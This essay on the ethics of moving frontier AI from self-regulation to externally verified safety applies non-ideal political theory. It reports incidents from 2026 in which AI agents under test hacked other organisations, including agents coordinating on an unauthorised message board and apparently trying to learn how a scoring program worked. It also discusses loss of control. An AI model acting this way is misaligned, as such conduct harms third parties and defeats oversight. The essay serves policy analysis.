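# The ethics of moving from current AI development to verified safe development

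## Current AI development and what verified safety would mean

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In late 2026, these companies still write most of the safety rules they work under and largely judge for themselves whether they have followed them. Many researchers and legislators, and now some of the companies' chief executives, want a stricter system in which a developer has to show outsiders that its work is safe before continuing.

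Verified safe development is AI development in which someone checks the claims that a system is safe and that its developer follows the rules, and is able to find them false. Moving to this arrangement raises ethical problems separate from whether the arrangement itself would be good. One developer may hold back while its rivals press on. Checks take time, and people who would have benefited from a new medicine in the meantime go without it. A government might force the change through in ways that wrong someone. Philosophers have debated reforms of this kind in what they call non-ideal theory, often focusing on world poverty or racial discrimination, and much of their work also applies to AI.

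### How a developer clears a frontier model

The company developing a frontier model decides whether to hold it back before training, before staff start using it, and before release to customers. It bases these decisions on its own safety framework, a published document that lists the dangerous abilities the company tests for and sets thresholds for them. A capability threshold is a level of ability (giving an untrained person real help towards a biological weapon, say) above which the company promises stronger safeguards. OpenAI calls its framework the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic calls its own the Responsible Scaling Policy. With a major release, the company usually publishes a system card, a report on the tests it ran and what they found. It may also invite outsiders to test the model before release, on terms the company sets. These outsiders include the UK's AI Security Institute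 and METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each delayed a model under standards they had set themselves. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January because it had raised its own standards for that step, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It also set a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help with research on later ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. In September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at finishing its tasks, a trait OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. The company's head of safety systems said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026). She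 may well have been right, but OpenAI set that bar and its own staff judged whether the model met it.

Developers can also release a model to only some users. Anthropic at first gave its model Mythos only to a small group of trusted partners, such as large technology companies and banks, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported.

The US government's role in this has so far depended mostly on developers' consent. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI, which had put requirements on developers. On 2 June 2026 he signed a new order that set up a voluntary review of the most advanced models before release, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the review.

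### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. (Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed for that company.) The text fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's briefing. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of it. Each company undertakes to set up four layers of control:

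- Internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as people intend) during training and deployment, and that keep it from breaking into other people's systems.
- An internal team that makes sure these controls work and repairs them when they do not.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work as intended.
- An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and sees to it that the company fixes what they bring to light.

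Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. The signatories agreed only that legislation might make sense in time. Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), calls the accord in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI open.

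The companies have since agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. On 3 December, after administration officials met with the signatories, the White House announced that each company would form its internal team and hire its external auditor by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by the same day, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports.

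The auditor is the most promising part of this, but the wording limits it considerably. The auditor assesses whether a company's controls work as the company intends, so a company with lax controls that run smoothly could get a clean report. Under the December timetable, the auditor may also be in place a month before the standards are.

Some binding law exists. Some US states require developers to publish safety plans or report serious incidents, Illinois requires safety audits, and in October 2026 California created a process for validating AI auditors. Congress has been considering a bill, the FRONTIER Act, that includes independent outside evaluation. Crowell & Moring's briefing covers all of these measures. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has opened an investigation of several AI companies, and Baker Botts expects the agency to compel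 testimony and documents. Such an investigation examines past conduct and does not clear models in advance.

### The breaches of July 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were undergoing a test of their hacking ability. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August report, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July. It announced the finding the next day.

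METR published its own findings on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents in the test isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring program worked, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive, if it was one at all. OpenAI's monitoring did not connect the attack with OpenAI until four days after the victim had gone public.

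On 30 July Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own. Its staff had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that its AI model, Claude, had hacked three organisations, which Anthropic declined to name. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026, in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, that the breaches went back to April and happened in misconfigured tests. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the case among half a dozen from the same few months.

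Anthropic looked for these breaches and published what it found, which counts in favour of self-policing. Still, the figure of three rests on the company's reading of its own records. Google's case is less favourable. Its Gemini model got into three companies' systems in May, also during a test, and according to KTVU, Google disclosed this on 18 September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had made inquiries. An outsider with a standing right to see the test records could have learned of the breaches without relying on a newspaper.

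We cannot calculate a failure rate from these incidents, because nobody outside the companies can count the tests that went well or the breaches that no one has noticed. In all three companies' cases, the damage came from testing, so even a strict check just before release would have come too late. That is one reason why Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to require a risk assessment before training and internal use, as well as before release. Mathur reports that his proposal would let a regulator block either training or internal use. Amodei makes the proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends in part on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". At present, holding a model back is mostly voluntary.

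### Two kinds of verification

Verified safe development needs two kinds of verification, which are easily confused. System verification checks whether an AI system is safe enough for a stated use. Compliance verification checks whether a developer or a state is doing what it agreed to do.

Suppose all developers agree to run a fixed set of tests on each new model before anyone in the company uses it. The tests measure how much the model can help with biological weapons, and the company may not use the model if it scores above a limit. One developer's model scores low, and inspectors find the test logs in order. A week later, the model breaks into another company's servers during a programming job. The developer has fully complied with the rule, but its system is still unsafe because the rule didn't cover hacking.

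Suppose instead that the developer skips the tests and uses the model for three months. Outside evaluators then examine the model at length, including for hacking, and find it safe enough for the work it does. The developer has still failed, even though the system passes. The failure matters because the developer did not know the model was safe enough when staff began using it, and because other developers, who lost time by keeping the rule, now have less reason to keep it again.

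*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, makes the same distinction for agreements between states. Inspectors might establish that a model scores below an agreed figure on a risk test, but someone would still have to show, through a separate analysis, that the test and the figure address the danger that worried the states.

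Verifying compliance alone is hard. Baker and colleagues divide it into two tasks, checking that a developer's declared computing is as described and checking that there is no undeclared computing, for instance in a hidden data centre. They describe six largely independent methods, from security features built into AI chips to whistleblower programmes. States could start using the methods that rely on people, such as staff interviews, with little preparation. The methods that rely on chips and on devices attached to them will probably remain possible to evade until engineers have done much more work.

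Under these definitions, the White House accord provides a weak form of compliance verification. Its auditor checks whether a company's conduct matches the company's own intentions, but the company itself decides whether a given model is safe enough.

Proposals for something stronger often include two instruments, the safety case and the embedded evaluator. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough in a particular setting. It helps with system verification because critics can examine the argument for a step that fails. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside an AI company with access to its systems, records and staff, and who can do both kinds of checking, depending on the terms of access. Anthropic committed to taking in such evaluators in September 2026, when *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called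 for slower development.

### Ideal and non-ideal theory

Ideal theory is about what a perfectly just arrangement would be, such as a fair tax system in which everybody paid what they owed. Non-ideal theory is about what is better, what to aim for and what is permissible when arrangements are unjust. One of its questions is what an honest taxpayer and the government should each do in a country where half the population cheats.

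The distinction comes from the American philosopher John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) shaped most later work on the subject. Rawls built his theory on the assumptions that everyone acts justly and that conditions are favourable, meaning that a society is developed enough to achieve justice. He knew that neither assumption holds in the real world, but he thought we had to start with them because only a theory of justice for good conditions would let us understand systematically the problems that arise in bad ones.

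Critics have complained ever since that such a theory is of little use to anyone who has to act. In *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory* (2012), the political philosopher Laura Valentini found that the two sides were often talking past each other because "ideal" had three meanings, each with its own contrast to "non-ideal".

One distinction is between full and partial compliance. Suppose the rule is that no developer starts training a frontier model until outside evaluators have accepted its safety case. If every developer follows the rule, each is delayed by some months, but none falls behind the others. If two of six ignore it, the other four fall behind, and the rule doesn't cover what they should do then. Valentini's later chapter, *The Case for Ideal Theory*, explains why this is a real gap. A duty to obey the law if most other citizens obey it gives no guidance to someone whose fellow citizens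 mostly do not. A principle designed for full compliance may be sound and still not apply to our world. Valentini also considers whether people owe exactly their fair share, more, or less when others shirk, and thinks that each answer fits some cases but none fits all.

A second contrast, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns how far facts may limit what a principle requires. G. A. Cohen held that facts should not limit principles of justice at all. Rawls allowed a few general facts to limit them, such as that resources are moderately scarce and people only somewhat generous. Political realists would allow many more, including greed and the existing distribution of power. In AI, a utopian principle might be that nobody may expose other people to a risk of catastrophe without their agreement. A realistic principle would require only what is achievable when developers compete for customers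 and the administration has, in Baker Botts' words, "repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation". The White House accord is roughly what can be achieved under those conditions.

Valentini argues that principles that ignore the facts tend to be ineffective, while principles that take in too many of them end up defending things as they are. In her example, justice requires the rich to give away 60 per cent of their income, but a theorist who makes allowance for selfishness might recommend one per cent. That may be sensible advice, since people might follow it, but it hides how badly the rich are behaving. The same mistake is possible in judging the accord. It is a fair achievement given what six competing companies would sign, but it falls short of verified safe development because it lacks an outsider who can find a company's safety claim false and stop the work. Valentini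 is drawn to the political theorist Joseph Carens's suggestion that the right amount of realism depends on what one is trying to find out. This seems the sensible way to read both verdicts on the accord, since they answer different questions.

The remaining contrast is between the end state and the transition. An end state is the lasting arrangement a reform aims for. For AI, it might be a regime in which licensed inspectors test every frontier model and a regulator can forbid its training. A theory of transition deals with the steps, such as whether to accept embedded evaluators now although they cannot forbid anything. Valentini notes that a small improvement can have a moral downside if it blocks a larger one later. This would be a serious objection to the accord if it had reduced the pressure on Congress, though there is no evidence yet that it has.

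It is useful to distinguish these senses because a plan can be ideal in one and non-ideal in another. The accord's requirements are realistic, and its timetable is meant for a transition. But it makes no provision for a signatory that misses the dates, so it is ideal in the sense that it assumes full compliance.

### Rawls's three tests for a step of reform

In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls wrote that under non-ideal theory, each step of reform towards a long-term goal has to be morally permissible, politically possible and likely to be effective.

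A government that secretly sabotaged every foreign data centre might well slow unverified training, but it would also cut off hospitals and banks that use the same machines. Most people would call that impermissible whatever it achieved. A treaty that opened all large data centres to inspectors looks permissible and might be effective, but its political feasibility is much less clear. Baker and colleagues observe that states may refuse to limit their own AI development while they cannot trust others to do the same. A pledge that every company signs and nobody checks is easy to arrange and harms no one, but it may have no effect.

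The tests depend on ideal theory more than they appear to. As Valentini reports, the philosopher A. John Simmons points out that nobody can call a step effective without saying what it is meant to achieve, or permissible without some account of what justice allows. For example, an AI safety measure could prevent another breach like the one at Hugging Face without giving outsiders a say over training. Whether it counts as effective depends on which of these was the aim.

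Six companies signed the accord, so it was possible. It is probably permissible too, although Crowell & Moring's briefing mentions antitrust suits over the companies' alleged coordination to slow development, and the accord commits them to meet regularly and set standards together. Its effectiveness is doubtful. Many developers already had internal safety teams before the accord, and OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks when the July breaches happened, so the additional internal controls and team largely repeat existing measures. The external auditor and the board committee could add something that was missing. The first evidence on either will come in 2027, mostly from the companies.

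## Four accounts of how to reform an unjust practice

Rawls's three tests assume that reformers have a long-term goal, because a step can be effective only relative to a goal. Many political philosophers think reformers don't need one, and a few think having one does harm. This dispute has produced four accounts of how to choose a reform. Philosophers developed them mostly for whole societies, but they also apply to a single practice such as building frontier AI.

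Suppose that a government wants to move towards verified safe development and can get one measure through its legislature this year. It is considering three:

- licensing today's frontier developers, who could go on training new models as long as they met the safety conditions in the licence
- halting new frontier training runs until outsiders can verify that the resulting models are safe
- admitting outside evaluators to the companies, with access to test records but no power to stop work, under rules that expire in two years

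If every developer would obey whichever law passed, we can set aside what a developer owes when its rivals do not comply. The government still has to choose a standard for judging the measures.

### Settling the target first

On the target account, reformers first decide what a fully just arrangement would look like, then judge each step by whether it leads there. Rawls thought this order was necessary because reformers need the ideal "to guide the course of social reform". Simmons gave the account its most developed form in *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* (2010), and Hendrix quotes it at length in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* (2010).

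Simmons adds a fourth test to Rawls's three: reformers should reduce graver injustices before lesser ones. He also reads the tests strictly, so that a policy must be possible and effective as part of a strategy for removing all of a society's injustices, even if it would be easy to pass and sure to remove a particular one. A policy that leaves people worse off for a while can therefore be the right one if the alternatives would permanently prevent full justice.

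He also explains why philosophers design the target as if everybody obeyed the rules. When two societies strictly follow rival principles, any difference in how they turn out comes from the principles. If some people cheat, the difference also depends on who cheats and how much, which makes the principles harder to compare. On this advice, a reformer deciding whether evaluators should approve a model before training or only before release would start by imagining each rule in a world where all developers follow it.

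The best-known argument for having a target compares justice to height in a mountain range. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen introduced the comparison to argue that we don't need a target, because we can tell which of two mountains is higher, or walk uphill, without knowing which mountain is the highest. Simmons and others replied that someone who only walks uphill will get stuck on the first hilltop. Reaching the highest peak may require going down into a valley, and you can't tell which valley to cross unless you know where the peak is.

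If the target is a regime in which a regulator can forbid a training run when outside evaluators reject the safety case, licensing looks most like it of the government's three measures, since a government that grants licences can also refuse them. Whether the government should therefore choose licensing depends on how it uses an ideal to guide reform. *Pursuing social progress* (Hankins, Muldoon and Wiens 2026) distinguishes a near-sighted way of doing this from a far-sighted one. Near-sighted reformers move to whichever reachable arrangement most resembles the ideal, so they would probably choose licensing. Far-sighted reformers plan the whole route, so they would want to know what the licensed companies will do in five years, when the government seeks the power to stop training. If the companies would successfully resist, the halt might be the better step, although it requires a greater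 sacrifice now and the target doesn't include a lasting ban on training.

### Starting from present failures

Sen set out an alternative, the problem-solving account, in *What Do We Want from a Theory of Justice?* (2006). On this account, reformers identify a particular injustice, find out what causes it, and compare the remedies they could put in place. They try to remove the injustice, regardless of how far the result is from perfection. Elizabeth Anderson took a similar approach to racial segregation in the United States in *The Imperative of Integration* (2010), and the political theorist David Wiens defended the approach in *Prescribing Institutions without Ideal Theory* (2012).

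Target theorists agree with problem-solvers that people could see slavery was unjust without any picture of a perfect society. Rawls himself treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable ideal had to fit. The two sides disagree about whether we need an ideal to judge harder cases, and the problem-solvers have a good argument that we don't. Suppose someone ranks possible regimes for AI by how far each falls short of one in which outsiders catch every false safety claim. She has to estimate how many false claims each regime would let through. Once she has those estimates, she can use them to rank the regimes directly, without comparing them to the perfect one.

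Ranking regimes by how closely they resemble the ideal can give the wrong answer. The economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster proved in 1956 that if a market can't meet all the conditions for efficiency, meeting more of them may not make it more efficient. The same goes for institutions. In a regime where every developer told the truth, employees would need no legal protection for reporting their employers. Repealing that protection today would make our arrangements more like the ideal in that respect, but would clearly make them worse. Similarly, even if race would make no difference to anyone's life in a just society, policies that ignore race now may entrench existing inequalities.

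A problem-solver advising the government might start with the breaches of July 2026. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on models that OpenAI already had and was testing, so a halt on new training runs would not have stopped that test. Licensing would have helped only if the licence set conditions for internal testing. Evaluators with access to the test records might have connected the attack with OpenAI sooner than the company itself did. The problem-solver would therefore advise the government to secure that access for evaluators.

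A different diagnosis could lead to a different conclusion, though. Hendrix argues that reformers need a theory of power, meaning a view of what keeps an injustice in place, and he sketches three. On a view he takes from John Stuart Mill, the main obstacle is custom, or ideas people have inherited and never examined. On Marx's view, it is the way a society organises production. On Michel Foucault's, institutions and accepted knowledge reinforce each other, so even the critics' judgement is suspect.

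Each of these fits AI to some extent. Perhaps developers check their own work because software companies always have, in which case a few years of outside evaluation might change what seems normal. Perhaps they do it because whoever releases first wins the customers. In that case, evaluators who can't stop anything will produce alarming reports while the race goes on, and the government needs a measure that slows everyone down. Or perhaps most people who know how to test a frontier model learned at the companies, and the evaluators will share the companies' idea of a good test. The July breaches are consistent with all three explanations, so a problem-solver who stops at the first plausible cause may pick a remedy that does little.

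Hendrix's view falls between the two accounts. He accepts that reformers have some implicit ideal in mind when they call one thing better than another. But he thinks they should begin with injustices they already know how to reduce, partly because he doubts anyone's ability to describe the ideal.

### Reforms that interact

The target theorists' best reply concerns what happens after a problem has been solved. Barrett (2020), in *Social Reform in a Complex World*, rejects the target account but thinks they are right about this. He notes that judging a reform takes a prediction as well as a moral view. To know whether a minimum wage would make a society more just, we have to predict its effects on jobs, prices and incomes, and then ask whether that outcome is fairer. Philosophers mostly argue about the moral part. Barrett is more worried about the predictions, because institutions interact,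 and he describes two ways in which they do.

He calls one of them combinatorial complexity, meaning that two reforms can each be good alone but bad together. Generous welfare programmes might make a country more just, and so might open borders, but a country that adopted both might be unable to pay for the programmes. The same could happen in AI. A law that made developers report every breach their models commit would probably do good, and so, perhaps, would a heavy automatic fine for each breach. But under both laws, a company would have a strong reason not to look for breaches. Anthropic, for example, might never have searched its own records for breaches if each one it found had carried a fine.

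The other, transitional complexity, arises when an early reform makes a later one harder to achieve, which is the problem Valentini raised. Even if a country could afford both welfare and open borders, opening the borders first might turn voters against the welfare programmes. Barrett mentions two common mechanisms. Lock-in happens when a reform creates a group that benefits from the new arrangement and can defend it. Backlash happens when a reform provokes an effort to undo it, as Prohibition did in the United States.

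Licensing carries a risk of lock-in. By the time the government wants stricter tests, the licensed companies will have hired staff and built systems around the old ones, and firms that never got a licence won't be around to argue for a change. The risk grows if the government also exempts existing products or firms from new rules, which is called grandfathering. The halt is more exposed to backlash. If it held up products that people were waiting for, voters might elect a legislature that repealed it and was unwilling to pass other reforms. As Barrett says, problem-solving would be enough if reforms did not interact in these ways.

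Hankins and colleagues complain that both sides have been guessing how much a problem-solver stands to lose, so they built a computer model to estimate it. The model consists of many artificial worlds, each a network of possible social states that differ in value, with paths between them. Some of the simulated agents, the problem-solvers, look for improvements on their present state, while others, the ideal-seekers, head for the best state in the network. In the first experiment, all the agents could move freely and knew the whole layout. The ideal-seekers always reached the best state, while the problem-solvers missed it in a large majority of cases and on average stopped well short of it. In the second experiment, Hankins and colleagues scattered obstacles across the network. The ideal-seekers still arrived more often than the problem-solvers, but they now failed at a substantial rate,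 and even those that succeeded often suffered heavy losses on the way.

This gives the mountain-range argument some support, and slightly more because it comes partly from Wiens, who has argued against targets for years. But the agents in the first experiment had a perfect map, and critics of the target account dispute that real reformers have anything like one. Hankins and colleagues present the first experiment's result as a baseline and say it would be hasty to settle the debate based on either result.

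### Objections to steering by a target

The epistemic objection is that nobody knows enough to use an ideal as a destination. Principles are not sufficient, because people who share them can still disagree about which changes are progress. Suppose three reformers agree that no company should train a frontier model unless outsiders could find out if its safety claims were false. The first wants competing private auditors, the second a state inspectorate, and the third an international agency, because she expects national inspectors to favour national companies. The second would probably see licensing by one government as a step forward. The third might well disagree, since the licensed companies would become national champions that their government wants to protect.

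So target theorists have to know which institutions would be best, which of them are feasible, and which steps would lead to them. They also have to know which end states people can reach without committing unacceptable wrongs, a condition Allen Buchanan calls moral accessibility. These judgments require long-range social prediction, which has a poor record. The political philosopher Gerald Gaus, drawing on Philip Tetlock's studies of forecasters, noted that even the best of them do little better than chance when they look much more than five or ten years ahead.

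*Political Ideals and the Feasibility Frontier* (Wiens 2014) shows why it is so hard to know what people could bring about. Wiens borrows from economics the idea of a production possibility frontier, the limit of what an economy can make with the labour, materials and methods it has. A society likewise has a limited stock of technology, money, institutions and willingness to act, and an arrangement is feasible only if the society could attain a stock sufficient to produce it. People can change the stock by converting one resource into another or by investing some of it to have more later. Wiens concludes that we can't reasonably expect aiming at an ideal to lead us to the best arrangement we could have had. In the case of verification, the chip-based methods still need so much engineering that whether a worldwide halt with inspections is feasible in 2030 depends partly on what governments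 pay for in 2027.

The moving-target objection is that the ideal will change while people are pursuing it. Reformers may change their minds about what justice requires, or conditions may change so that different institutions would best serve the same principles. Karl Popper argued that this makes the method futile, since each step towards the old ideal may turn out to have led away from the new one, which is no more likely to last.

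AI governance already has a small example of this. A few years ago, a reformer could reasonably have aimed for a strict outside check before every release. That check would have come too late for the breaches of 2026, which happened during testing. It may still have been a good idea, but it wasn't worth giving up other reforms for, and a reformer who had done so would now have reason to regret it.

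Defenders of the target account usually respond by requiring less of an ideal. Berg (2019), in *Incomplete Ideal Theory*, thinks that non-ideal theory on its own fails because of the problem Lipsey and Lancaster found, while a complete ideal doesn't accommodate people's disagreements about how to make progress. She proposes giving up completeness and relying on what the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls incompletely theorised agreements, in which people agree on a particular measure without agreeing on the theory behind it. For example, someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and someone who only wants companies to be honest with their customers can both insist that an outsider should see the test records. Other defenders add that an ideal may be a best guess that reformers revise as they learn.

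A partial ideal avoids some of the difficulty, but critics can fairly reply that the parts everyone can agree on tend to be obvious, and that people usually arrive at those by noticing an injustice, as they did with slavery. The less obvious parts depend on the rest of the ideal. Whether a good regime would include licences, for instance, depends on who else has the power to stop a dangerous project. Admitting that an ideal is provisional doesn't make it any easier to achieve, and reformers who expect to revise it have little reason to accept a large and certain loss today to get closer to it.

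The objections therefore weaken the target account but don't refute it. A partial target, such as having an outsider who can judge a safety claim false and stop the work, can still decide between two otherwise equal measures, and it can help a government notice that a comfortable arrangement is becoming permanent. It can't by itself justify the kind of sacrifice that Simmons had in mind.

### Choosing reforms that make later reforms easier

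If problem-solvers neglect the long run and target theorists can't foresee it, reformers need another way to take it into account. Barrett proposes that they make institutions "better at getting better". A society does well by this standard if it can try many promising solutions, keep those that work, drop the rest, and learn from both. Barrett still wants people to diagnose problems and propose remedies, but he treats each remedy as a hypothesis. He developed this experimentalist account further with Allen Buchanan in *Social Experimentation in an Unjust World* (2023), where they describe reform as a trade-off between using what we already know and exploring to learn more.

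An experimentalist may deliberately choose something that cannot be ideal. Suppose one of several new drugs would end a pandemic, the others may have severe side effects, and nobody knows which is which. The best outcome would be to give everyone the right drug today. Running trials first rules that outcome out, because trials take time, but it is plainly the sensible course. Similarly, an experimentalist prefers laws with expiry dates to constitutional clauses that no one may amend, and is wary of any reform that creates a powerful group with a stake in keeping it.

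Of the government's three measures, this seems to favour the rules for evaluators, which lapse after two years. But the government would learn little from those two years unless it varied the terms, perhaps by letting evaluators watch tests live at some companies and read the records afterwards at others. Someone would also have to compare what each group found, and the legislature would have to consider the comparison before it voted on renewal.

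The expiry date also helps opponents of the rules, who only have to delay the legislature until the rules lapse. A company might co-operate just enough to avoid a scandal while it waits. The government could instead let the rules continue unless a review recommended ending them, which would make them almost as easy to correct and much harder to outlast. Barrett and Buchanan acknowledge that flexibility and knowledge generally help whoever has power, and that people with bad aims can use them too.

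A more serious difficulty is that experiments are useful only if people can correct their mistakes. A two-year trial of evaluators is easy to reverse, but the training that continues during it may not be. If a developer could irreversibly lose control of a model, the halt would keep more options open than the trial, since a government can allow training later but can't take back a model that has escaped. An experimentalist who thought this likely would have to support the halt, even though people would then learn much less from studying new models. Some experimentalists would doubtless look for a middle course, allowing training only where a failure could be contained.

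### Ideal theory as ideology

Charles Mills, a philosopher of race, argued in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005) that ideal theory serves the interests of the privileged. Ideal theorists, he wrote, rely on idealisation "to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". They describe a society without domination, so they never have to study how domination works. Mills thought this omission must benefit people whose own lives are already close enough to the ideal for it not to bother them. It couldn't benefit women, the poor or people of colour, he thought, since they need an account of what is being done to them. By "ideology" he meant a set of ideas that reflects a group's unjust privilege and helps to keep it going, whether or not the theorists intend this.

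Defenders of ideal theory reply that some philosophers have used it on behalf of the groups Mills had in mind. They add that requiring theory to always have a practical benefit might itself serve the powerful, because it discourages people from imagining a society very different from the present one. Mills's charge and this countercharge are both speculative, since neither side has much evidence about how political philosophy affects politics. Both also depend on one kind of theory crowding out the other, so they are less of a concern in a field with plenty of each.

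Mills's complaint reached technology ethics through work on fairness metrics. A fairness metric measures how equally a system treats different groups, such as the gap between a bank model's loan approval rates for Black and white applicants. Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton argued in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) that much of this research is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers imagine how the numbers would look in a fair world and then adjust the system until its numbers match. But a bank can close the gap by rejecting more white applicants, which helps nobody, and closing the gap by any method doesn't change what made the groups' finances differ. According to Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, Fazelpour and Lipton found that this approach systematically neglects injustices, distorts harms and gives little guidance in real cases. They recommended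 studying the causes of an injustice with evidence and using human judgement to understand the setting.

Estrada wanted to know why researchers find ideal theory so attractive. He observed that AI ethics had grown quickly without much visible effect on the industry. One of his explanations is that the field draws people from many disciplines. A computer scientist and a philosopher can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and start work, but deciding what fairness requires of a particular police force is much harder. Another is that technology companies fund much of the research, and scholars who discuss abstract principles can avoid awkward subjects such as labour conditions at those companies. Estrada presents this as a structural explanation and does not accuse anyone of bad faith. His short workshop paper relies largely on his own impressions of the field and does not survey what researchers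 publish, so its claims are better read as hypotheses worth testing than as findings.

Technical work on AI has arguably taken the opposite approach. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, points out that developers no longer try to write a complete moral code into their systems. They ask people which of two answers is better, train the model towards the preferred ones, and patch failures as they appear. This doesn't require anyone to say what a perfectly just AI would do. Pattison takes the method's success as evidence that developers can do without an ideal to aim at, though he allows that ideals may matter more for long-term planning and across cultures. The success looks less complete after July 2026, because a person comparing two answers will not notice an agent breaking into a server, and developers can only patch failures that someone notices.

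Rory Gillis defends ideal theories of AI governance, which describe the institutions and norms that should govern AI in the future. One such theory might describe what a research lab committed to safety would write into its constitution. Critics worry that these visions are dangerous because people who believe in one may ignore present suffering or force everyone into the same way of life. Gillis replies that a vision can leave room for many ways of life, and that people can treat it as a goal to revise. Critics also doubt that these visions help anyone to act. Gillis answers that they can help people choose between policies. If people want AI to take over only the dull work, governments should encourage systems that work alongside humans, but if they want it to do all the work, a universal basic income makes more sense.

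His answer about danger again relies on the provisional ideal, which has the weakness already described. His point about policies is stronger. Two governments might both admit evaluators this year, but one might expect to license private companies indefinitely while the other expects to bring frontier development under public control. They would want the evaluators to collect different information, and it would help to know that at the start.

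A critic in Mills's tradition would probably want to change the terms of each of the government's three measures rather than pick one as it stands. She would ask who wrote the licence conditions, and would expect a licence drafted with today's companies to define safety in ways that those companies can meet. She would also ask whose injuries count, because companies that test for biological weapons and hacking may pay less attention to people whom the police watch with AI, or to the workers the industry depends on. An evaluator who is paid by a company and reports to its board will find it hard to raise such matters. She would also question the halt, because somebody has to decide when safety has been verified, and that could easily turn out to be the same small group of experts. Her changes would include letting people outside the industry help choose the evaluators and having the evaluators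 report to the public.

### Where the accounts agree and where they part

All four accounts give reasons against a licence that freezes today's standards. Target theorists object that it may block something better, and experimentalists that it will be hard to undo. Problem-solvers object that it would preserve the conditions in which the July breaches happened. Critics of ideology would add that the standards suit the companies that helped to write them. Because these objections rest on such different reasons, a government should probably take them seriously.

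They also agree that outsiders should see the test records, whatever else the government does. Problem-solvers want this to deal with a known failure, experimentalists want it in order to learn, and critics of ideology want it because the companies' own account of themselves is not enough. Target theorists will support it as long as it doesn't become a substitute for the power to stop a training run. The government could address that worry by legally requiring the review after two years to consider whether evaluators should have that power.

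The four accounts disagree about the halt. A target theorist can justify large losses now if she is confident that the halt would lead to a better regime and that milder measures would prevent that regime. Few people have grounds for that confidence. A problem-solver needs to show that new training runs cause the harm. The July breaches don't establish this, though they may be a sign of worse to come from more capable models. An experimentalist's view of the halt depends on whether the worst mistakes could be corrected afterwards. A critic of ideology wants to know who would bear the burden of waiting and who would decide when the halt was over.

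Much of this disagreement is about how sure people must be of a distant benefit before they accept a loss today. For most reforms, the critics of targets have the better case. A government can repeal a bad welfare policy after some years of damage, but some failures of frontier AI might leave nobody able to correct anything. None of the four accounts includes an estimate of how likely that is. Someone who puts the chance high will find reasons to support the halt in at least three of them, while someone who puts it very low will find a halt hard to justify on any of them.

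## The case for stopping until safety can be verified

Nobody knows how likely frontier AI is to cause an irreparable disaster. Whether a halt is justified seems to depend on that likelihood, but people who want developers to stop now think it is enough that the danger is serious and that no developer can show it to be small.

### The argument from imposed risk

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

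1. It is wrong to expose people to a grave risk of death if they have not agreed to it.
2. There is serious reason to think that building ever more capable AI could kill most or all of humanity, and hardly anyone has agreed to that risk.
3. Present methods cannot show that the risk is small.
4. People whose work may endanger others on this scale must show that the risk is small before they go on.
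5. Therefore developers must stop the work that creates the risk until they can show that it is small.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) defends a version of this argument in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He imagines a taxi reaching a canal bridge just as it begins to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes. Any sane passenger would refuse, because the jump carries a 1 per cent chance of a crash that kills the passenger, two close relatives and the driver.

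The paper, dated 6 August 2025, is about whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, should release the model GPT-5. OpenAI released it the next day, and no catastrophe followed. That doesn't show the decision was right, because exposing people to a risk can be reckless even if no one is harmed.

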